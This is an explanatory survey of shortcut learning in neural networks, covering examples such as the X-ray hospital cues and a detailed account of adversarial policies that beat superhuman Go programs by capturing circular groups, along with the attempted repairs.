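# Shortcut learning in deep networks: rules that work on typical inputs and fail on rare structured ones

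## What shortcut learning is and why ordinary tests miss it

Shortcut learning is a common failing of trained neural networks. A network learns a rule, which researchers call a shortcut, that scores well on data like its training data. The shortcut gives wrong answers where it differs from the intended rule, which is the one the designers wanted and is correct on every valid input. The two rules can agree on so many inputs that the difference goes unnoticed for a long time. For instance, Go programs stronger than any human player misjudge the safety of a group of stones that closes into a large ring, which seldom happens in ordinary games.

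*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), grouped many such failures under one name. Its examples include image classifiers that recognize cows by the grass around them, and a language model that judged arguments better than chance by detecting the word "not". The survey also recounts a similar case in animals, an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences of color, although rats see color poorly.

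### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in successive layers. Training starts from examples, each of which pairs an input (an X-ray, say) with the answer the network should give, its label. A loss function turns each answer into a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Training tries to make the average loss over the n examples small:

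L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

Here θ is all the parameters, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss on that example.

The standard method for reducing this average is gradient descent. As *The New Associationism* (2026) explains, the computer works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss most, makes that change, and repeats the process many times. Using all the data at every step would take too much computation, so each step usually uses a small random subset, called a "minibatch", as *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) notes. The intended rule affects this procedure only through the labels. Two parameter settings that produce the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, no matter how much their outputs differ on other inputs.

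To check the result, developers hold back part of the data. A typical split puts 70% of the examples into training, 10% into a set for decisions such as when to stop training, and 20% into a final test. Because the split is random, the held-out examples come from the same source in the same proportions as the training examples. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". The training distribution is the relative frequency of each input in training, and data with other frequencies, lengths or structures are out-of-distribution.

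*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) recalls the basic result that justifies testing on held-out examples. For any fixed parameters, the gap between the average loss on n random examples and the average loss over the whole source shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A few thousand held-out examples therefore measure average performance well, but the result applies only to the average over that source.

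### What a layer can pass between parts of an input

What a network can easily compute depends partly on how its layers move information around. A convolutional layer, long the standard choice for images and game boards, computes a new value at each position from a small window of neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore travels only a short distance per layer, one position if the window is three positions wide. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the first and fifth positions of a row can affect the same value only after two layers. A network built this way needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of a large input.

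In an attention layer, each position computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every other position. The layer turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the "values" stored across the input. A single layer can therefore combine information from the two ends of a long text. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a network from such layers, without convolution, and called it the transformer. Most large language models are based on it. They also noted that averaging over many positions blurs detail, and they countered this by running eight smaller attention operations side by side in each layer.

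Both designs have a fixed number of layers (the original transformer used six to read its input). This matters for shortcuts because it limits a single pass to a fixed number of rounds of exchange, however long the input is. A rule that follows a chain at one link per layer runs out of layers if the chain is long enough. Some tasks have a parallel method that avoids this, and a language model that writes out intermediate steps gains extra rounds because it reads its own output back in. Even so, a fixed number of layers makes some rules much easier to represent than others.

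### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on i.i.d. test data but fail on out-of-distribution tests. This definition comes from sorting all possible rules by the tests they pass. They illustrate it with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

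| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures of the same kind | Pictures with the objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a memorized list | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

The memorized list is an extreme case of overfitting, which held-out tests reliably catch. Location is the shortcut, and more pictures of the original kind would never expose it. A network with three fully connected layers did learn location. It easily classified new pictures of the original kind but fell to random guessing once the objects moved. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A test with objects of random size would expose that rule but not the location rule, because an out-of-distribution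 test finds only shortcuts that rely on features it changes.

The training pictures don't favor location over shape, so the network's choice of location comes from its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Often the cause is the best-known form of inductive bias, simplicity bias, which favors rules that are easier to compute. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it from using location in this way. They also concede that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. Someone who wanted a detector of corners would consider the shape rule a mistake.

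### Making the definition exact

Defining a shortcut as a rule that performs well in one setting and fails in another doesn't specify what the network has to rely on. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, specify this for one large class of cases. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it carries no such extra information. They define shortcut learning as the predictor's reliance on the spurious part.

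The definition involves two distributions, so whether something is a shortcut depends on where people will use the network as well as on how they trained it. It also measures what the spurious part adds to the core part, so correlation with the answer is not enough to make a feature spurious.

An experiment by Tanaka and colleagues illustrates the definition. Their model predicted which of two optimization algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their size. The researchers then stretched and squeezed the values of the test problems without changing their order, so the algorithms behaved as before and the correct predictions stayed the same. The model's R², a score on which 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, dropped from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the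 stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 both times, so the less reliable model had looked almost twice as good on the ordinary test.

The definition requires dividing the input into a part that matters and a part that does not. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition. It avoids the division by treating a feature as any function of the whole input that takes as many values as there are possible answers. It then examines a network's answers on pairs of inputs where two features conflict. For example, the task might be to say whether a handwritten digit, colored red or green, is below five. On pairs that differ in color but share the right answer, a network that goes by color gives two different answers where it should give the same one, and scores −1. On pairs that share a color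 but differ in the right answer, it gives one answer where it should give two, and scores +1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores, here 1. A network that goes by the digit scores 0 on both sets, so its bias is 0.

The formula is general, but it does not distinguish a systematic shortcut from scattered mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that some shortcut feature exists whenever a network is right on some inputs and wrong on others. This is unsurprising, since the network's own output will normally qualify as such a feature. The formula measures how much a network relies on a suspected feature once someone has named it. To tell whether the errors are systematic, one still has to check whether they follow a simple rule.

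### Irrelevant cues and incomplete procedures

Most of the literature concerns cue shortcuts, in which the network relies on something irrelevant to the question. The standard example comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

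Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, with or without the token, and the fact that one network can identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the 2020 survey's authors, therefore goes further than the evidence when it describes the pneumonia classifier as looking only at these tokens.

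Zech and colleagues provided better evidence by experimenting on the training data. They assembled training sets of equal size that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on familiar hospitals and fell on Indiana. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, it scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641, respectively.

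Later models still learn shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edited real X-rays to add a single disease and found that current diagnostic networks also changed their estimates for other diseases. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines cues that people can hardly see, mainly traces of JPEG compression. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robot control networks that act on a visual cue that accompanied an instruction in training, and tests for this by pairing the cue with a different instruction.

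In a procedure shortcut, the network uses the relevant input rather than a stray cue, but it runs an incomplete procedure that skips a step or a case which rarely affects the answer. The Go programs are an example, since the stones they misread are the ones that matter. György and colleagues give a simpler one, in which the task is to decide whether the first of two 20-digit binary numbers is at least as large as the second. A rule that tests whether the first is strictly larger gives the same answer except when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one in a million random pairs (1 in 2²⁰). Their theorem implies that with fewer than about 524,000 random examples, any learning method has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. They conclude that some shortcuts are not the fault of the particular learner.

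Ties are valid but rare inputs in the training distribution. A rare structural case is an input like this, whose arrangement breaks an assumption that the shortcut relies on. Other examples are loops, long chains and long gaps. Splitting the input into core and spurious parts doesn't help here, because every digit of both numbers is relevant. However, the intended rule is usually much clearer than it is for photographs, where people can disagree about what makes an image a picture of a cat. There is no dispute about which of two numbers is larger, so errors can be confirmed without human judgment.

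A network that departs from the intended procedure has not necessarily learned a shortcut. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a network to imitate insertion sort, which orders a list by moving one item at a time into place. After four steps, the network's internal state already decoded into sorted order for half of 64 test lists, although insertion sort itself never finished before step 14. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this departure a shortcut, but it is one in the sense defined above only if it fails on some valid list. If the goal is just a sorted list, a faster method that always works would be an improvement.

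### The arithmetic of rare errors

A held-out test can in principle reveal a shortcut that fails on rare inputs from the training distribution. Whether it does depends on how often the failures occur. Suppose a structure occurs in 1 input in 1,000, and the network's rule fails on half of those inputs and no others. The error rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and accuracy is 99.95%.

A test of 10,000 items contains about ten inputs with the structure, and the rule gets about five of them wrong. A test of 1,000 items has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. Because the rule can also get such inputs right by luck, the chance that the test shows no errors of this type is higher, about 61% (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). A tester needs roughly 6,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. For ties between 20-digit binary numbers, the tester needs over three million.

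Even when a test turns up these errors, the tester may not recognize their pattern, because real networks also make other mistakes. If this network errs on a further 1% of inputs for unrelated reasons, the test of 10,000 inputs returns about 105 errors, and the tester has to notice that five of them share a structure. Sorting the results by structure would make the problem obvious, since the network is right only half the time on those inputs, no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question. But a tester can sort the results this way only after suspecting that the structure matters.

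György and colleagues attribute the problem to how loss is measured. Ordinary training and testing use the average loss, so rare inputs count for little. The alternative is to use the worst loss on any valid input. If a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, the network in the example has an average loss of 0.0005 and a worst-case loss of 1. They show that doing well on the worst input is equivalent to doing well under every possible distribution of inputs, and they argue that systems meant to reason should meet that standard. The standard is severe, and they accept that it makes no sense where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition.

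Average accuracy is a fair summary as long as the frequencies of different inputs stay the same, but they can change. If we use the same network in a setting where every input has the troublesome structure, its accuracy drops from 99.95% to 50%. An opponent who can choose the inputs and knows which half of these fail can reduce it to zero.

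## How superhuman Go programs misjudge circular groups

In a game, the opponent chooses many of a program's inputs by making half of the moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won almost every game by capturing a circular group, which is a connected group of stones that closes into a large ring (the paper calls it a cyclic group). A player with a few months' experience might well have saved these groups, but KataGo usually left them undefended until it was too late, even at settings that make it far stronger than any human.

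### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one color on adjacent points form a group, and an empty point adjacent to any of them is a liberty of that group. Points are adjacent only along the lines, not diagonally. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass. Players score points for the area of the board they hold, White gets a few extra for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

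An eye is an empty point that a group completely encloses. If the eye is the group's last liberty, the opponent can capture the group by playing there. Otherwise the move fails, because the new stone has no liberties and captures nothing. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open. Players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture.

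The stones around a false eye belong to two separate parts that only a stone on the eye point would connect. The opponent can surround one part until the eye is its last liberty, then capture that part by playing there. The owner can prevent this by filling the point, but that destroys the eye.

Often two enemy groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes. The players then race to capture, each trying to fill the other group's liberties first. In the simplest case, where the groups have no eyes and share no liberties, the group with more liberties wins, so a group with five loses to a group with eight no matter who starts. If they have the same number, whoever moves first wins. A small counting error can therefore reverse the judgment of which group survives.

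Circular groups often end up in such races, with an enemy group inside the ring and other enemy stones outside it. To judge the race correctly, a player has to count every liberty along the ring exactly once.

### How KataGo chooses moves and learns

David Wu built KataGo by extending the methods of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. KataGo's core is a convolutional network that takes the board as input. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, and at each stage it stores 256 numbers for every point on the board. Each of the 256, taken across the whole board, is called a channel. The network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move, from the policy head, and an estimate of the chance of winning, from the value head.

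KataGo can improve on these first estimates by looking ahead. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each time, it follows moves from the current position until it reaches one it has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that new position. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

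V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average value estimate of the positions searched beyond that move, and P is the policy head's probability for the move. N counts the positions in the tree from this point on, n counts those beyond the move, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search does the same from the opponent's perspective. The number of visits is the number of positions the search examines before KataGo moves, and KataGo tends to play the move that received the most visits.

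KataGo learns by self-play, training on games against itself in which it uses search to choose its moves. The policy head learns to predict the moves that the search preferred, and the value head learns to predict the winner. Search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has stronger play to learn from, and each improvement in the network also strengthens the search. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than the final version of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program.

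Part of the saving came from knowledge of Go. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary code computes some facts about the position, including liberty counts, and gives them to the network as extra input. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another addition, a mechanism that combines information from the whole board in a single layer. AlphaZero's network had no similar mechanism.

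A program that learns by self-play trains on the positions that arise in its own games. If two copies of KataGo seldom build a large ring, the network gets little practice at judging one. KataGo is still extremely strong at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues estimate that their version plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best human players at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, its Elo rating is more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked human, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

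### Training an adversary

An adversary is a program trained only to beat one fixed opponent by exploiting its errors. Wang and colleagues trained one with a modified form of self-play, in which it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took the move from KataGo's policy head rather than from the adversary's own network. This requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions but not access to its parameters.

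The adversary started as a small network with random parameters, which would lose nearly every game to a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a later version whenever the adversary was winning more than half of its games. Once the adversary could beat the latest version, they gradually raised KataGo's visits to 131,072.

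An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and that adversary then lost every game. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to capture circular groups. The researchers had not known about this weakness.

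Wang and colleagues trained the new adversary for about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute they estimate was used to train KataGo. It played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. They then tested it against KataGo without the patch, giving the adversary 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
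| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it is not a practical cure, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. An expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

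Search has trouble correcting this mistake because it relies on the same value head. While the ring is still on the board, the value head tends to score the position as a win for KataGo, so the search has to reach the capture to correct the score. Training the adversary against deeper search seems to have lengthened the gap between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. In a sample of the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, that gap averaged 8.4 moves, compared with 6.4 in wins by an earlier version of the adversary against a KataGo that searched much less.

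The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary. These results would be very hard to explain if the adversary were winning through general skill.

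### How the ring gets captured

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and its estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, which left the center to KataGo.

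At move 74, the adversary began using the apparently dead stones in an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had joined into a ring. As late as move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move. It played elsewhere and the ring was lost, although the game continued for another 109 moves.

In games of this kind, the value head typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then the estimate collapses, often only one move before the capture. The final score depends heavily on that capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, displays eight games in which KataGo had ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

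Even KataGo's wins are weak evidence that it recognized the danger. The expert examined ten of them, and in every one the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, usually with moves that would also make sense for a player finishing off a won game.

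### Other programs and human players

The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

The other programs can have low rates and still misjudge rings. Wu reported in comments on the website LessWrong that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all misjudged positions with circular groups badly when tested on them directly, as KataGo did. An adversary first has to get its opponent to build the ring, and a different style of play can make this harder even if the opponent's judgment is no better.

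A person can also use the adversary's method without a computer's help. Wang's colleague Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well, when each program was using 100,000 visits.

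Pelrine first builds a group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and makes the capture certain before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Other players soon won with the same method. In a forum discussion, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one member posted a win by hand against a KataGo program with a small search budget. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs that have lost to this type of attack.

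Pelrine won by hand using a general idea that works across many positions and against several programs, which suggests that the networks share a mistaken way of judging rings. His success rules out the kind of failure seen in image classifiers, which can fail because of tiny changes to many pixels in patterns that mean nothing to a person.

### Wu's explanation: counting around a loop

Wu proposed that the mistake comes from how convolutional networks move information. Each layer reaches only neighboring points, so the network has to relay information about a large group from stone to stone over many layers. Training adjusts each of these layers separately.

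Wu suggests that some channels learn to carry liberty counts along a group. Suppose a stone has neighbors of its own color to the east and west and a liberty to the north. If a count of three arrives from the east, the network adds the stone's own liberty and sends four west. If a count of one arrives from the west, it sends two east. At this stone, the network computes the group's total as 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

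This method is exact for any group without loops, even one with branches, provided the network has enough layers to cover the group's length. Only one route connects any two stones in such a group, so each stone's liberties are counted only once. Where several branches meet, the network sends each branch the sum of the counts from the others. A count stops when it reaches the end of a branch.

Because a circular group has no ends, liberty counts travel around it in both directions, return to where they started and enter the total again. The total alone doesn't show which liberties it already includes.

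A toy example makes the size of the error clear. It illustrates the hypothesis and does not come from measurements of KataGo. Take a ring of 12 stones with five liberties, and assume that each liberty touches only one stone, so that the loop is the only possible source of double counting. Number the stones in order, and let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties that touch stone i. Let Aᵢ(t) and Bᵢ(t) be the counts that have arrived at stone i from its two sides after t rounds. Both start at zero, and each round updates them as follows:

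Aᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ₋₁ + Aᵢ₋₁(t)

Bᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ₊₁ + Bᵢ₊₁(t)

The total at stone i is ℓᵢ + Aᵢ(t) + Bᵢ(t). On a straight chain, a missing neighbor contributes zero. On a ring, stones 12 and 1 are neighbors, so the numbering wraps around.

After 30 rounds, the total at any stone covers the stone itself and 30 steps in each direction, or 61 stone-visits. The ring has only 12 stones, so the method counts each of the five liberties about five times and gets a total of about 25 (5 × 61/12). The table shows the total at stone 12 when the liberties touch stones 2, 3, 5, 9 and 10. In the straight chain, stone 12 is at one end.

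| Rounds | Straight chain of 12 | Ring of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 |
| 18 | 5 | 15 |
| 24 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 |

For a chain, the count stops growing once it is correct, but for a ring it keeps growing. After t rounds, the count for a ring of n stones is about (2t + 1)/n times the true count, so after 30 rounds the count for a ring of 30 stones would be roughly double the true one.

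Suppose the ring of 12 is in a capturing race against a group with eight liberties. The ring has only five liberties, so it is losing, and its owner must act at once if the ring can be saved. But if it appears to have 25, it seems completely safe and a move elsewhere looks better. KataGo plays this way when it ignores a ring that is about to die.

A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring it had already counted. Wu argues that this would take up more of the network and be harder to learn, for almost no benefit. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but the network needs only a few layers to recognize them.

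If Wu is right, this is a procedure shortcut. The network would be adding up all incoming liberty counts when it should count each liberty once, and this fails in the rare case where a group forms a large loop.

The network could make the same mistake with eyes. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on another Go forum, Wu, posting as lightvector, described a rule that follows a group in every direction and adds up its eyes, its liberties or both. On a ring, this rule could count a single eye twice, which would be a worse error than counting extra liberties because a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. Wu added that many circular groups are alive, so even a wrong count often gives the right answer. This further reduces any pressure on the network to learn a better rule.

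### False eyes and the two-headed dragon

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu gave a second example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but fails on loops. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. The eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of them, and usually real otherwise.

The rule works because the corners connect the four stones next to the eye. If one corner is missing, those stones are still connected through the other three. If two are missing, the stones split into two parts that only the eye point would join, and the opponent can try to capture one part. The eye and its eight neighbors fit inside the window of a single convolutional layer, so a network can easily learn the rule.

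The corners show only whether the two parts are connected nearby. In a shape players call the two-headed dragon, the same two parts meet again at a second eye on the far side of a loop. Both eyes look false by the corner rule, but the group is alive. To capture either part, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and the first stone would fail because each part still has the other eye as a liberty.

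The corner rule makes a safe ring look dead, which is the opposite of the error in the liberty example, where repeated counting makes a weak ring look safe. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed out that KataGo mistakes wins for losses as well as losses for wins when it judges circular groups. That would be odd if KataGo were merely overconfident about its own groups.

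The two-headed dragon also confuses people at first, but Wu observes that they usually grasp it quickly once someone explains it. He thinks such shapes occur in KataGo's training games but too rarely for the network to have learned them well, so it applies what it learned from ordinary groups.

### How strong is the evidence?

The best evidence that loops cause the errors comes from edited positions. Wu compared positions where a group forms a closed ring around an enemy group with similar positions where the ring has a break. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings but had no trouble with the broken ones, even though the inner group was still surrounded. This held whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the group inside.

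Wu was answering a reader who doubted the theory because KataGo can solve other problems where a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo does well on those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one. Wang and colleagues made similar edits. In one position they swapped the colors of two stones, which opened the ring without changing the score, the best moves, or any group's liberties or safety. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

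The results on smaller boards fit as well, since the adversary built rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12 and won only on those sizes. Partway through training, however, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. KataGo thus seems unreliable at judging large groups in general, though its errors about rings are the most likely to persist when it searches.

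These experiments show that closing the loop matters, but not that the network is counting the same liberties more than once. The network would also misjudge a ring, and recover when the ring was cut, if it were miscounting eyes or some other quantity that builds up along a group.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They changed the color of one stone in a position from a real game, which opened a ring and left the state of play almost unchanged. They then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, on the two boards. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board.

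The same channels stood out in a position the researchers built by hand and, less strongly, in one where the ring was safe. When the ring was already open and the researchers moved a stone without affecting it, the channels showed nothing unusual. The channels also differed between this version of KataGo and a later one trained on circular groups. They therefore respond to the ring itself, not just to any small change on the board.

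Wang and colleagues found that the overall difference between the original and retrained networks was already pronounced by about layer 21, and they concede that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the misjudgment. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation would change, which would have been a more direct test. A running count should vary from stone to stone as it builds up, so channels that change across the entire board may instead hold a later result, such as an estimate of who is ahead.

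KataGo's extra inputs raise another problem for the simplest version of the theory. Ordinary code already gives the network liberty counts, so it is unclear why the network would need to count them again. One possible answer is that a capturing race often depends on more than the literal count, because the opponent may need a preparatory move before filling a liberty, and a large eye can take many moves to fill. The network still has to combine such details along the group, and it could do so by the method Wu describes. The same reasoning applies to eyes. But this makes the theory less specific, since researchers could no longer simply look at the board to find the quantity that goes around the ring.

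Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a Go program built on a transformer was vulnerable to the same kind of attack, so the role of convolution is also in doubt.

Wu put his confidence in the general account at just over 70%, and allowed that some details might be wrong and that other effects might contribute. Nobody has yet found a liberty-counting circuit, meaning the channels and connections that would carry out this procedure, in KataGo or any other Go network. In the discussion where Wu presented his theory, Haoxing Du, a researcher who had studied the inner workings of Leela Zero, reported that a group working on a related liberty-counting problem had not got very far. Du had not examined the attack. In his later interview with Go Magic, Wu still said that people are "not entirely sure why" neural networks make this mistake.

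## Attempts to repair the Go programs

The obvious repair is to train KataGo on the positions it gets wrong, which is a form of adversarial training. Wu began this in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues found the attack. Researchers have since tried training attacker and defender against each other for longer, and using networks that rely less on convolution. Adversarial training reliably stopped the attacks used in training. But whenever researchers trained a new adversary against a repaired program, the adversary learned to win again, usually by capturing a slightly different ring.

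### Starting games with a ring on the board

KataGo seldom builds a large ring in ordinary self-play, so Wu wrote a set of starting positions with rings by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. He had 0.08% of self-play games, or one in 1,250, begin from these positions, which is roughly how often he thinks rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally. KataGo plays both sides to the end, and the value head learns from the result whether the ring survived. As online players found other arrangements that fooled KataGo, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

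Wu had already used the same method to correct how early versions of KataGo played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, by adding positions from it to the training games. But the Flying Dagger is a single sequence, whereas rings vary in size, shape, and the kind of enemy group they enclose.

Adding rings to KataGo's training stopped the original adversary from winning any games. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired network, and it won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks that had trained on rings for longer.

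| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Retrained adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Same, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

Each row has its own adversary, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting worse. The repair had some effect, since the original adversary had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired program. The adversary for December 2023 also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because fewer shapes still worked.

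In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary's games to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Another adversary beat the May network using a larger, oblong ring. It was trained from an earlier adversary for a further 293 V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it defeated. Training the earlier adversary had taken over ten times as much compute as this further training.

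The adversary with the oblong ring also worked against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of its games, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%. The December network therefore had a weakness that the adversary trained against it had not found. An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on a program's vulnerability, because a better attack may exist.

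Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also copied the new attacks. The narrow attack took him over 20 attempts against the December network at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he succeeded on his third attempt, even with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The gift: a failure without a ring

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones when a rarely relevant rule prevents KataGo from recovering them. The adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the network is already superhuman.

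The rule is positional superko, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position. In the simplest version of the gift, three points A, B and C lie in a row. KataGo plays White and has a stone on B, while A and C are empty. White stones block A's other sides, and black stones block C's.

1. White plays C. The stones on B and C now form a group whose last liberty is A.
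2. Black plays A and captures both stones.
3. White would like to play B and capture the stone on A. But this would leave a white stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before step 1, so the rule forbids it.

The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that this exchange revives one of its dead groups. KataGo could have prevented this by playing A itself, which connects its stone to the others.

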